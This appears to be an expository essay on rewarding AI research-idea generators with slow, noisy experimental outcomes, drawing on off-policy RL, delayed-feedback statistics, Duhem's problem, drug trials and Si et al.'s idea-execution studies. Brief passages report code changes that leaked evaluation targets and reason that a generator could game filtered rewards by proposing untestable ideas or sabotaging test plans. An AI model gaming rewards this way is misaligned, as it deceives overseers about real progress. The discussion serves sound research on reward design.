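Bandit theory treats the learner as one continuous decision-maker, but AI developers replace their models. If a result takes 8 years and a new model appears every six months, 16 generations pass between the proposal and its reward, and the reward then applies to a policy that nobody uses any more.

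The policy-gradient update from the first section assumes that the current policy proposed the idea. Importance weighting is the standard way to use results from an older one. It multiplies each result by the ratio

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is the probability that the new model would propose the idea, divided by the probability that the old model would have. If the new model is three times as likely to propose it, its result counts three times. On average this gives the right answer, as long as the old model had some chance of proposing everything that the new one might. Developers need to have kept the old probabilities, or the old weights from which to calculate them.

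The reweighted estimate can have high variance. For example, an old model might propose repairing a gene 1% of the time and blocking a protein otherwise, while the new model proposes gene repair 90% of the time. Each gene-repair result then gets a weight of 90, and each protein result a weight of about 0.1. On average, 100 old proposals will include one for gene repair, and there is a 37% chance they will include none. If gene repair succeeds 20% of the time and blocking a protein 5%, the new model's true success rate is 18.5%, but the estimate from 100 old results has a standard error of 40 percentage points. If the new model had proposed the 100 ideas itself, the standard error would have been about 4 points.

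A shift of that size can build up over sixteen generations without a dramatic change in any one of them. If the odds of proposing gene repair rise by about 53% each generation, they end up nearly 900 times higher.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, a reliable estimate needs roughly e^D old results, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over the new model's proposals. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a proposal consists of independent yes-or-no choices, each with a 50% chance of yes under the old model and 80% under the new one. A reliable estimate then needs about 47 old results for proposals with 20 choices, about 15,000 for 50 choices, and over 200 million for 100. Since a written proposal contains hundreds of words, weighting by the probability of its exact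 text is hopeless after 16 generations. Developers would have to compare broad kinds of idea and accept a cruder correction.

Researchers can also cap the weights, which stops a few results from dominating but introduces a bias, because the capped results are the most informative about what the new model does. Engineers who train language models face a small version of this trade-off, because their systems often learn from answers that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. Much of this work uses GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

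*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* reports that, in 2026 tests, accuracy fell for all three algorithms it compared when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. Doubling the interval cut the largest learning rate that kept training stable by about half. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a long period of improving reward did not show that a run was safe.

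*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) instead attributes the damage to updates that lower the probability of answers the current model has already become less likely to give. The usual cap keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and loosening it to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning from old answers. In *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025), a method that removes only the most extreme weights matched training on fresh answers in tests with six models of up to 32 billion parameters, even when the data were at least 256 updates old.

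This is good evidence that old data can be useful. But 256 updates are small steps within one training run, and the model at the end still closely resembles the model at the start. Sixteen generations could involve new architectures and new training data, and nobody has shown that the same techniques would work across changes that large.

A simpler way to use a late result is to train a predictor of which ideas succeed. This requires no importance weights, because only the credit to the old policy goes stale. If blocking the protein slows the disease, that is true whichever model proposed it. Developers have to be careful when rewarding the newest generator directly, because it may have been exposed to the result by the time the trial's findings are available. Rewarding it for proposing the idea would then reinforce recall.

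### Ideas with no result yet

Censoring can make slow ideas look less successful than they are. Suppose slow ideas succeed 40% of the time and quick ideas 20% of the time. All the quick ideas have resolved, but only 30% of the slow ones have. Out of 100 slow ideas, 12 have succeeded, 18 have failed and 70 are pending. If developers count the pending ideas as failures, the slow ideas have a measured success rate of 12%, and training favours the quick ideas even though they succeed half as often.

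One correction is to divide by the share that has resolved, which gives 12% / 30% = 40%. This is the success rate among resolved ideas. It is correct here because successes and failures resolve at the same speed. The table shows what happens when they resolve at different speeds. In every row, 40 of the 100 ideas will eventually succeed and 30 have resolved so far.

| | Successes so far | Failures so far | Pending counted as failures | After dividing by 30% |
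|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 12% | 40% |
| Failures resolve sooner | 6 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 6% | 20% |
| Successes resolve sooner | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 24% | 80% |

If failures resolve sooner, the corrected figure makes slow ideas look no better than quick ones. If successes resolve sooner, the corrected figure is double the true success rate of slow ideas. The right divisor is the share of eventual successes that have already resolved, which is 15% in the second row and 60% in the third. Dividing by this share gives 40% in both rows. But nobody can observe the share directly, because it depends on how many pending ideas will succeed. Developers would have to estimate it from older ideas that have had time to resolve.

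In science, it is plausible for failures to arrive either sooner or later than successes. A compound that poisons its first volunteers fails within weeks, while a successful one has to pass every later trial. But among the multiple sclerosis drugs in the previous section, failure took longer than approval. Laboratories also often don't publish failures, so these stay pending forever in anyone else's data.

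Online advertisers had the same problem on a much shorter timescale. They want to predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy the product, an event they call a conversion. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with conversions that came up to a month later. A customer who hasn't bought anything after an hour may still do so, while one who hasn't after a month probably won't. Chapelle fitted two models together, one for whether a customer will ever buy and one for how long a buyer takes. If p is the probability of ever buying and buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, then

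P(no purchase after time t) = (1 − p) + p · e^(−λt)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Fitting this formula treats customers who haven't bought so far partly as failures, and more so as time passes. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the advertiser needs the delay model only during training, then discards it and keeps the model of p.

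The same calculation works for an idea. If an idea starts with a 40% chance of success, successes take 10 years on average, and failures are never announced, the chance that it will still succeed is 29% after 5 years without a result and 8% after 20. A developer could assign those fractions as provisional rewards instead of choosing between 0 and 1. If failures are announced, the formula needs a separate delay for them, so that p · e^(−λt) stays the same and (1 − p) shrinks as failures come in.

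Later researchers relaxed Chapelle's assumptions. According to *Follow the Prophet* (2021), Yoshikawa and Imai dropped the assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution, and Ktena and colleagues avoided modelling the delay during data collection. The Ktena system immediately labels every click a failure, adds a second copy labelled a success if the customer buys, and adjusts the training for the false failures. This resembles giving a provisional reward at a review date and correcting it later, but an advertiser can make the correction within days, while the model that made the prediction is still in use.

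Advertisers also see huge numbers of clicks and know within a few months how nearly all of them turned out, so they can learn the distribution of delays. A field in which ideas take 20 years to validate has few complete records, and those describe how the field worked 20 years ago. But even in advertising, *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) found that a model given every true outcome still predicted late conversions less well than early ones. If slow scientific ideas are also harder to judge, a generator that learns mainly from early results will be weakest on the slow ideas, whose results are missing.

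Some cases have no statistical solution. Manegueu and Vernade (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, compare an option that always succeeds but whose results never arrive with one that always fails. A learner that sees only the successes that arrive can't tell the two apart. Similarly, data on how long past ideas took can't show how many ideas still pending after the longest recorded wait will ever succeed.

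### How many results does it take?

Suppose every result were immediate, accurate and complete. A generator might still not get enough of them. Imagine that one kind of idea succeeds 10% of the time and another 12% of the time. A standard calculation gives the number of tested ideas needed in each group to detect the difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection (the "power"):

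n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The bracket contains the variance of a single result in each group, and the 0.02 is the difference in success rates. The two groups together need about 7,700 tested ideas. A programme testing 100 ideas of each kind a year would take 38 years.

Larger differences take fewer ideas to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 ideas per group, and telling 20% from 40% takes about 80. But if only 30% of the slow ideas had resolved, developers would have had to start more than 260 to get 80 results, and those results would still need to be representative of all the slow ideas started.

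A learner can improve without statistically significant results. With 400 ideas in each group, the 12% group would score higher about four times in five, so a generator that favored the higher-scoring group would improve on average. A neural network can also pool evidence across related kinds of idea, though neither of these helps much when a field produces ten results a year.

In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah (2021) defines research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He thinks it is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months. A researcher therefore finds out only a few times a year whether they chose a good problem. Feedback on a single experiment can come within hours or days, so people tend to get better at designing experiments sooner than at choosing projects.

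If a researcher gets results on, say, five ideas a year, a 40-year career provides 200. That is half the number needed to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one, so researchers who do develop good taste can't be learning it by counting their own successes. They learn much more from each result than whether the idea worked. A failed experiment may show that the compound never reached the protein, or that the protein matters only early in the disease, and either finding is relevant to many other ideas. They also learn from other people's results, which Olah recommends comparing with one's own expectations. He points out that someone who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and other people will eventually test some of the rest.

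His other exercises replace outcomes with quicker judgements, which he expects to provide orders of magnitude more feedback, though of lower quality. In one, a researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. An AI developer makes the same trade-off by rewarding ideas that are judged promising or by using interim estimates.

That trade depends on the quality of the mentor. Olah's article includes a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thought most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas everyone had dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be asked for advice.

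## Did the idea fail, or its execution?

A failed trial in the protein example could mean that the idea was wrong or that the trial was a poor test of it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that every experiment in physics leaves this doubt. A hypothesis predicts a result only together with assumptions about the instruments, the materials and much else, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If a hypothesis T and an auxiliary A together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone can't determine which.

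Duhem left that choice to the physicist's "good sense". Developers who train an idea generator need a more quantitative answer, because each update raises or lowers the probability of similar proposals by some amount. For them, the main auxiliary assumption is that the execution was sound, meaning that the test could have shown the idea to be right if it was.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

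Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did, and less probable if it did worse. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used the theorem to explain an episode in astronomy that had made scientists look dogmatic.

Astronomers had noticed that the Moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers took his result as a triumph for Newton. In the 1850s John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the same observations now counted against the theory. Yet hardly anyone doubted it, and astronomers instead gave up an auxiliary assumption that most of them had thought plausible, that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. They were right to, because tides slow the Earth's rotation, which makes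 the Moon appear to speed up.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reduced the calculation to one line. Write o for the odds of a hypothesis, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If T and A are independent beforehand, the odds of the theory after the refutation are

o′(T) = o(T) / (1 + r · o(A))

Here r is the share of the theory's rivals, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, that would have predicted the observation even if the auxiliary were true. Dorling put r at 1/50, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory were just as hard to reconcile with the Moon's observed motion. He gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and the auxiliary 0.6 (1.5 to 1). The observation then lowers the theory's probability only to 0.897, but lowers the auxiliary's to about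 0.003.

The small value of r protects the theory, even when it starts out less probable than the auxiliary. Dorling showed this by swapping the starting probabilities. With the theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.07. If every rival had predicted the observation, r would be 1 and the theory would fall from its original 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling's example of an unprotected theory is Marx's, which predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have predicted, so Marx's supporters could not reasonably put all the blame on an auxiliary.

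A drug trial is more like Marx's case than the Moon's. The obvious alternative to "blocking this protein slows the disease" is that blocking it doesn't, and in that case the trial would very likely fail.

Michael Strevens proposed a different treatment in 2001. He wanted to isolate the effect of learning that a hypothesis and its auxiliary are not both true, apart from anything else that the evidence might reveal. For independent T and A, the result is

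P(T | not both) = P(T) · (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) · P(A))

This is what Dorling's formula becomes when r is 1. The starting probabilities now matter a great deal, because the more confident one was in the auxiliary, the more the probability of the hypothesis falls. Strevens's formula can be used without estimating how well the rivals explain the result, but it is exact only if the result carries no other information about the hypothesis, which is rarely true of real results.

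A more basic objection comes from error statisticians, who judge a test by how likely it was to expose an error if there was one. They point out that a Bayesian can make almost any distribution of blame look rational by choosing suitable starting probabilities. On their view, the calculation describes how a person with certain beliefs should revise them, but someone has to test the auxiliary to find out whether it is false. Dorling's defence was that his conclusion survives large changes in the inputs. Even with a starting probability of 0.99 for the auxiliary, the theory falls only to 0.75 and the auxiliary still falls further, to 0.165. But that defence depends on a small r, and r is a guess about what nineteenth-century astronomers would have believed, including about theories nobody had thought of.

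The error statisticians seem right that reasoning alone can't settle whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is to blame. But testing the auxiliary assumption directly also gives a Bayesian a much better starting probability, so both approaches support running that test next.

### A failed trial of the protein idea

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the protein idea has a 0.60 probability of being right and the trial has a 0.70 probability of being sound, independently of the idea. A positive result has a probability of 0.9 if both hold and 0.1 otherwise. The trial fails. There are four possible explanations:

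| Idea | Execution | Probability before | Probability of failure | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Right | Unsound | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Wrong | Sound | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

Each value in the last column is the third column times the fourth, divided by the total, 0.564. The first two rows add up to a 0.36 probability that the idea is right, and the first and third add up to a 0.52 probability that the execution was sound. An outcome reward of 0 scores the idea as wrong despite its 0.36 probability of being right.

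Now suppose the laboratory had first run a positive control, a test of something already known to work. If the known treatment produces the expected response, the equipment and methods can detect at least that effect. Suppose this result raises the probability of sound execution to 0.95 before the trial. The same failure then lowers the probability that the idea is correct to 0.19. The next table adds a third case, in which the laboratory uses an unfamiliar method and has only a 0.30 chance of executing the test soundly.

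| Probability of sound execution | Idea after a failure | Idea after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The control makes much more difference to a failure than to a success, because a success is itself evidence that the execution was sound.

Checking the execution after the trial can also help. If blood samples show that patients never absorbed the compound, only the two "unsound" rows remain, and the probability that the idea is right returns to 0.60, so the developers have learned nothing about the protein from the failure. If the samples and every other check show that execution was sound, the probability drops to 0.14.

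These numbers also show how raw outcomes mislead a generator. With the same assumptions, an idea with merit m (its probability of being right) and a probability q of sound execution succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8qm. Two kinds of idea could each be right 60% of the time, yet the kind that laboratories execute soundly 95% of the time would succeed in 56% of trials and the kind they execute soundly 30% of the time in only 24%. Training on raw outcomes would steer the generator firmly away from the second kind. Developers who knew q could recover the merit as

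m = (success rate − 0.1) / 0.8q

But dividing by a small q also magnifies the noise, so estimating the merit of the hard-to-execute kind of idea with the same precision would take seven or eight times as many trials.

### How much of a result belongs to the idea

So far execution has been either sound or unsound, but laboratories differ by degrees. If the outcome is a measurement, such as how much a treatment slows a disease, one can write it as a sum:

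outcome = idea + executor + interaction + noise

- The idea term is how well this idea does on average, across all the executors who might test it.
- The executor term is how much better or worse this executor's results are than other executors' results for the same ideas.
- The interaction is how much better or worse this executor does with this particular idea, as when a laboratory that specialises in cell cultures takes on an animal study.
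- Noise is whatever would change if the same executor tested the same idea again.

If the terms are independent, the variance of the outcome is the sum of their variances. Reliability is the share of the variance in ideas' scores that comes from the ideas. With illustrative variances of 1 for ideas, 1 for executors, 0.5 for the interaction and 1.5 for noise, a single execution has a reliability of 1/4. If an idea scores 2 points above average, the best guess is that its merit is only half a point above average.

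Repeating the test helps, but how much depends on who repeats it:

| Design | Variance not due to the idea | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One execution | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 0.25 |
| Four runs by one executor | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5/4 = 1.875 | 0.35 |
| Four different executors, new ones for each idea | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.57 |
| The same four executors for every idea | (0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 0.5 | 0.67 |

Repeating a test in one laboratory reduces only the noise, so reliability can never exceed 0.40. Using several laboratories also averages out their differences. When the same four laboratories test every idea, a laboratory that always gets good results raises every score equally, so the executor term drops out of the comparison.

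The last design has a drawback that isn't in the table. A generator trained on the results of four fixed laboratories will learn which ideas suit those laboratories. For example, if none of them works with living animals, ideas that need animal studies will look worse than they are, and collecting more results from the same four won't correct the error.

### Executor-specific baselines

Developers can remove part of the executor term without repeating any tests, by letting the baseline in the policy-gradient update depend on who carries out the test:

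advantage = G − b(s, e)

As before, G is the return and s is the state. Here e is the executor, and b(s, e) is the average return when e tests ideas proposed in s.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a strong laboratory succeeds with 30% of average proposals and a weak one with 10%. With a shared baseline of 0.20, an average proposal has an expected advantage of +0.10 at the strong laboratory and −0.10 at the weak one, only because of where it was sent. With a separate baseline for each laboratory, both expected advantages are zero. A success at the weak laboratory then has an advantage of +0.90 instead of +0.80, and a failure there has an advantage of −0.10 instead of −0.20.

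Subtracting a laboratory's baseline works if the laboratories receive ideas of similar quality. If the strong laboratory accepts only the most promising proposals, part of its 30% comes from the ideas, and subtracting it would penalise the generator for proposing them. Developers can best fix this by assigning ideas to laboratories at random. Where that isn't practical, they could send every laboratory a few reference ideas with known answers and estimate its baseline from those.

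A laboratory's baseline also needs to average enough earlier results. With the variances above, the average of k results has an error variance of 3/k, while the executor differences it is meant to remove have a variance of 1. A baseline from fewer than three results therefore adds more noise than it removes. A better baseline gives the laboratory's own average a weight of k/(k + 3) and the overall average the remaining weight. The laboratory's own average then gets half the weight with three results and nine-tenths with 27.

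Even a perfect executor baseline raises the reliability of one execution only from 0.25 to 0.33, because the interaction between executor and idea remains, as does the noise. Developers could capture some of that interaction by keeping a separate baseline for each executor with each kind of idea, but each baseline would then have even fewer results behind it.

### The price of repeating a test

With the same variances, a reliability of 0.8 takes 12 executions per idea if each idea has new executors, or 8 if the same executors test every idea. Laboratories can run these executions in parallel, so the repetition need not add to the reward delay, but it leaves fewer tests for other ideas.

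For training, testing fewer ideas several times each is often worse than testing more ideas once. Suppose developers can run 400 executions and want to know how good one kind of idea is on average. If they test 400 ideas once each, with executors drawn at random, the standard error of the average is 0.10. If they test 100 ideas four times each, it rises to 0.13. Repeats make each idea's score more accurate, but they leave fewer ideas to average over, and ideas of the same kind differ in quality. A policy-gradient update averages over many ideas, so unreliable individual scores usually harm it less than having few ideas does.

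Repetition is more useful when someone has to act on a single idea. Before starting a clinical trial, a company would want to know whether the protein result holds in more than one laboratory. Whether repetition is practical also depends on its cost. Several groups can repeat a cell experiment for a small fraction of the cost of a trial, but hardly anyone would pay for four clinical trials of the same compound just to give a generator a less noisy reward.

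### What happens in real laboratories

The variances above are invented, and real ones are hard to find because scientists rarely have several people execute the same idea. Drug development provides some indirect evidence. In 2012 Pfizer scientists published a review of 44 of the company's programmes that had reached a decision in Phase II, when trials usually first test whether a drug works in patients. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) says those decisions were made between 2005 and 2009. Most failures were due to lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism.

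The reviewers looked for three kinds of evidence about execution: that enough of the drug reached the part of the body where it was supposed to act, that it bound to its target there, and that binding changed what the target did. Zhu (2021) reports in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* that 8 of the 14 programmes with all three kinds of evidence advanced to Phase III. None of the 12 with no evidence or only partial evidence advanced, and 2 of the 18 in between did.

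The review is better evidence that a failed Phase II trial was often a poor test of the idea behind the drug than that better execution would have rescued many of the failures. Kelly and West write that nearly all the terminated programmes failed to test their mechanism adequately, but Zhu's counts don't support that, because 6 of the 34 programmes that did not advance had all three kinds of evidence. The difference between 8 of 14 and 0 of 12 is large, but it doesn't establish that the checks caused the successes. Scientists can measure binding most easily for targets they already understand well, and those may be better targets in the first place. Managers may also have stopped some programmes because the evidence was missing.

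*Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* describes the case of BNC210, a drug developed by Bionomics that did no better than placebo in a Phase II trial for post-traumatic stress disorder. The proposed explanation was that too little of the drug had reached patients' bloodstreams. Bionomics tested this by making a tablet that the body absorbed better and running another trial. In 2023, it reported that the drug had narrowly beaten placebo. A reward of 0 for the first trial would have been premature, although one narrow success is not yet a validated result.

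Psychologists have measured more directly how much a result depends on who tests the idea. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues had 15 research teams independently design studies to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. They then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. An outcome reward based on any one of these studies would have depended heavily on which team designed it.

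Landy and colleagues found that team skill accounted for practically none of the variation. In the sum above, the executor term was close to zero, and much of the variation came from how well a particular design matched a particular hypothesis. An executor-specific baseline would have achieved almost nothing, because no team was consistently better or worse than the others. Only testing each hypothesis with several designs would have helped. The hypotheses also accounted for a considerable share of the variation, and the pooled results supported two of the five.

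The study measured skill only at designing materials, because the organisers ran all the versions themselves. Laboratories that have to keep cells alive or synthesise a compound could easily differ more. An AI agent that runs the test can also introduce its own failures, such as a bug in its code.

Many Labs 5, a large collaboration published in 2020, examined what happens when experts improve the execution. It took ten published psychology findings from an earlier replication project, which had found a statistically significant effect for only one of them. That project's plans for testing the ten findings had drawn complaints. For each finding, the collaboration revised the protocol and put it through expert peer review before collecting data. Several laboratories, typically six or seven, then ran both the old and revised protocols. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies,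 0.11 in the first replications, 0.04 in the new runs of the old protocol, and 0.05 in the runs of the revised one.

The critics had predicted that a better protocol would bring the effects back, but on the whole it didn't. Expert review can't guarantee sound execution, and ten disputed findings are a small and unusual sample. Still, Many Labs 5 made poor execution a less plausible explanation and made it more likely that the original claims were at fault, much as the positive control did in the protein example.

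### When execution becomes an excuse

If developers excuse every failure that might be due to poor execution, no idea can be judged a failure. Astronomers who expected to find a planet near Mercury could always blame their telescopes, and a company can always find a flaw in a failed trial.

Bayes' theorem doesn't prevent this by itself. In the protein example, suppose that four trials fail, each with a separate 0.70 chance of being sound. The probability that the idea is right falls to 0.36 after the first failure and to 0.03 after the fourth. But if all four trials use the same compound, and the doubt is whether it blocks the protein, then either all of them have that flaw or none does. The probability then never falls below 0.31, even after a hundred failures. Strevens's formula gives the same value, because the hundred failures establish only that the idea and the compound are not both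 good. A new test has to replace the doubtful part of the old one, so trying a second compound would be more informative than ninety-nine further trials of the first.

Developers also learn more slowly from failures if they invent excuses after seeing the result. If they respond to each failure by lowering their estimate of the probability that the execution was sound from 0.70 to 0.30, it takes three failures to reduce their confidence in the idea about as much as one should have. They are most tempted to do this when they hoped the idea was right.

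Discarding botched tests can inflate an idea's measured success rate, because people tend to look for flaws only in disappointing results. Suppose a kind of idea is always wrong and laboratories execute its tests soundly 30% of the time. With the earlier numbers, 10% of the tests come out positive by chance. If developers discard the unsound failures but keep all the successes, the measured success rate rises from 10% to 27%. A generator trained on these results would learn to propose ideas that are hard to test, since their failures are the easiest to blame on execution. If it also writes the test plans, it could raise its measured success rate further by writing plans that are likely to go wrong.

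Whoever judges the execution should therefore choose the checks beforehand and apply them equally to successes and failures, ideally without knowing which is which. Psychiatric researchers, for example, sometimes compare a new drug with both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, they call the trial negative and attribute the result to the new drug. If neither beats placebo, they call it a failed trial, because it could not detect even a treatment that works. Since they chose the comparison in advance, nobody can change how the trial is classified to suit the new drug's result.

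Fidelity checks measure whether the executor did what the plan required. For a drug that acts on the brain, Zhu describes sampling the fluid around the brain and spinal cord to see whether the drug gets there, scanning the brain to see how much of the target it occupies, and recording electrical activity to see whether it has any effect. He advises researchers to decide before they start what the smallest effect that counts will be. He also warns that a drug can pass all these checks and still not help patients. If such a drug fails in the trial, the result counts against the idea rather than its execution.

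Zhong and colleagues require every hypothesis in their system to come with a plan for testing it, a list of alternative explanations, and criteria, written before anyone interprets the results, for which outcomes would support it, weaken it or be inconclusive. One of their examples concerns patients leaving intensive care. Falling creatinine in the blood usually means that the kidneys are recovering, and the hypothesis is that patients whose urine output stays low despite this are more likely to die or return to intensive care within 48 hours. If the pattern still improves predictions after accounting for the rest of the patient's condition, that supports the hypothesis. If the improvement disappears, that weakens it. If too few patients die or return to give a stable estimate, the result is inconclusive. The system also separates checking whether an analysis ran correctly from judging what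 it shows about the hypothesis.

The "inconclusive" category is especially useful when rewards depend on outcomes. If a test fails its controls, the generator's weights can be left unchanged, so the idea is neither rewarded nor punished. Developers should still penalize kinds of ideas that keep producing inconclusive results for the wasted tests. Otherwise, the generator could avoid failure by proposing untestable ideas.

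No list of checks will be complete. A chemist testing Prout's hypothesis in 1880 could have confirmed that the chlorine was pure and the balance accurate, but nobody knew to check for a mixture of atoms with different weights. Developers should therefore be willing to reopen an old failure when someone discovers a new way the test could have gone wrong. That discovery justifies retesting the idea with the new flaw added to the checks, but the reward should change only if the retest succeeds.

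## What happens when AI ideas are run and rewarded?

Testing an idea in AI research often means writing and running a program, so researchers have been able to test machine-generated ideas in large numbers. Chenglei Si at Stanford University led two such studies. People carried out the ideas in the first study, while software did so in the second and the results served as rewards for training.

### Forty-three researchers test ideas

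*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which experts rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. The experts gave the AI ideas higher scores.

To find out whether those ideas also worked better, Si and his co-authors recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. Each chose some preferred topics and received a randomly chosen idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

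| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas lost 1.88 points on effectiveness and human ideas lost 0.05. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures.

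Worse execution of the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain this. Participants had to list every change they wanted to make, and they could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. Reviewers rated faithfulness to the original idea at 6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones, and code quality at 3.58 out of 5 for both. Participants did spend less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), which Si and colleagues attribute to the small sample. In six AI projects, participants replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusions.

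After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas score significantly better on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project are based on the same execution, so they aren't independent. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

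Before the ideas were tested, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see its results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The AI ideas had an advantage in the first round of scores, but it disappeared when people tested them. A generator trained on those first scores would have learned to imitate the AI ideas anyway.

The second set of scores is still reviewers' opinions of short papers, not validated results. All the ideas were about prompting, and only one person carried out each one, so any single idea's score depends heavily on who that person was.

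### An automatic executor

Reinforcement learning is impractical when each idea requires a hundred hours of expert work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea written in ordinary language and returns a score. They gave it two tasks. In the mathematics task, an idea had to improve the program that trains a small model to solve mathematical problems. The score was the model's accuracy, which was 48.0% with the original program. In the pre-training task, an idea had to improve how a small language model learns to predict text within 25 minutes. The score was 1 divided by the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error.

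The system has three parts:

- **Implementer.** It sends the idea and the existing program to a coding model, which writes ten versions of the necessary change. If a version does not fit the existing program, the coding model can revise it up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
- **Scheduler.** It checks what hardware the experiment needs and assigns the job when that hardware is free.
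- **Worker.** It runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the program crashes, the worker stops.

A change can fit the existing program without doing what the idea described, so some scores may reflect a different idea. During development, several changes also gained an unfair advantage by letting the language model see the words it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues had to lock down the evaluation.

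The researchers first used the scores for evolutionary search, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In each round, they gave the generator earlier ideas and their results. At first, half of its new ideas were variants of ideas that had beaten the starting program and half had to differ from the earlier ones, but the share of variants grew over time. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy on the mathematics task reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The 69.4% is probably slightly too high because it is the best of about 500 scores on the same set of problems. The best pre-training idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had cut it to 2.1. With two of the three models used, the search stopped improving early.

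Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to generate ideas. At each step, the model generated 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the pre-training task. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps, but the best score in each batch did not trend upward.

The generator had also become repetitive. On the pre-training task, the number of proposals based on two simple ideas rose from 51 to 119 out of 128. One idea replaced the model's method of keeping its internal values in a suitable range with another standard method, and the other averaged the model's weights over recent points in training.

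The search used Claude models and GPT-5, which are much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the result does not show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general.

### How the average can rise without better ideas

When failed runs count as zero,

average reward = share of ideas that run × average score of those that run

The reward can therefore rise because more programs run, even if none of them gets better. In the search on the mathematics task, the ideas that ran had average accuracies of 44% to 48%, depending on the model and the kind of idea. Suppose Qwen3-30B's ideas that ran averaged 45% throughout its training. Then 56% of its ideas ran at the start (0.253 / 0.45) and 76% at the end (0.343 / 0.45), and this increase would account for the whole gain in reward. Some of the gain may instead have come from avoiding harmful ideas. But Si and colleagues found that ideas produced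 after longer reasoning ran less often, and that the generator's reasoning became much shorter during training.

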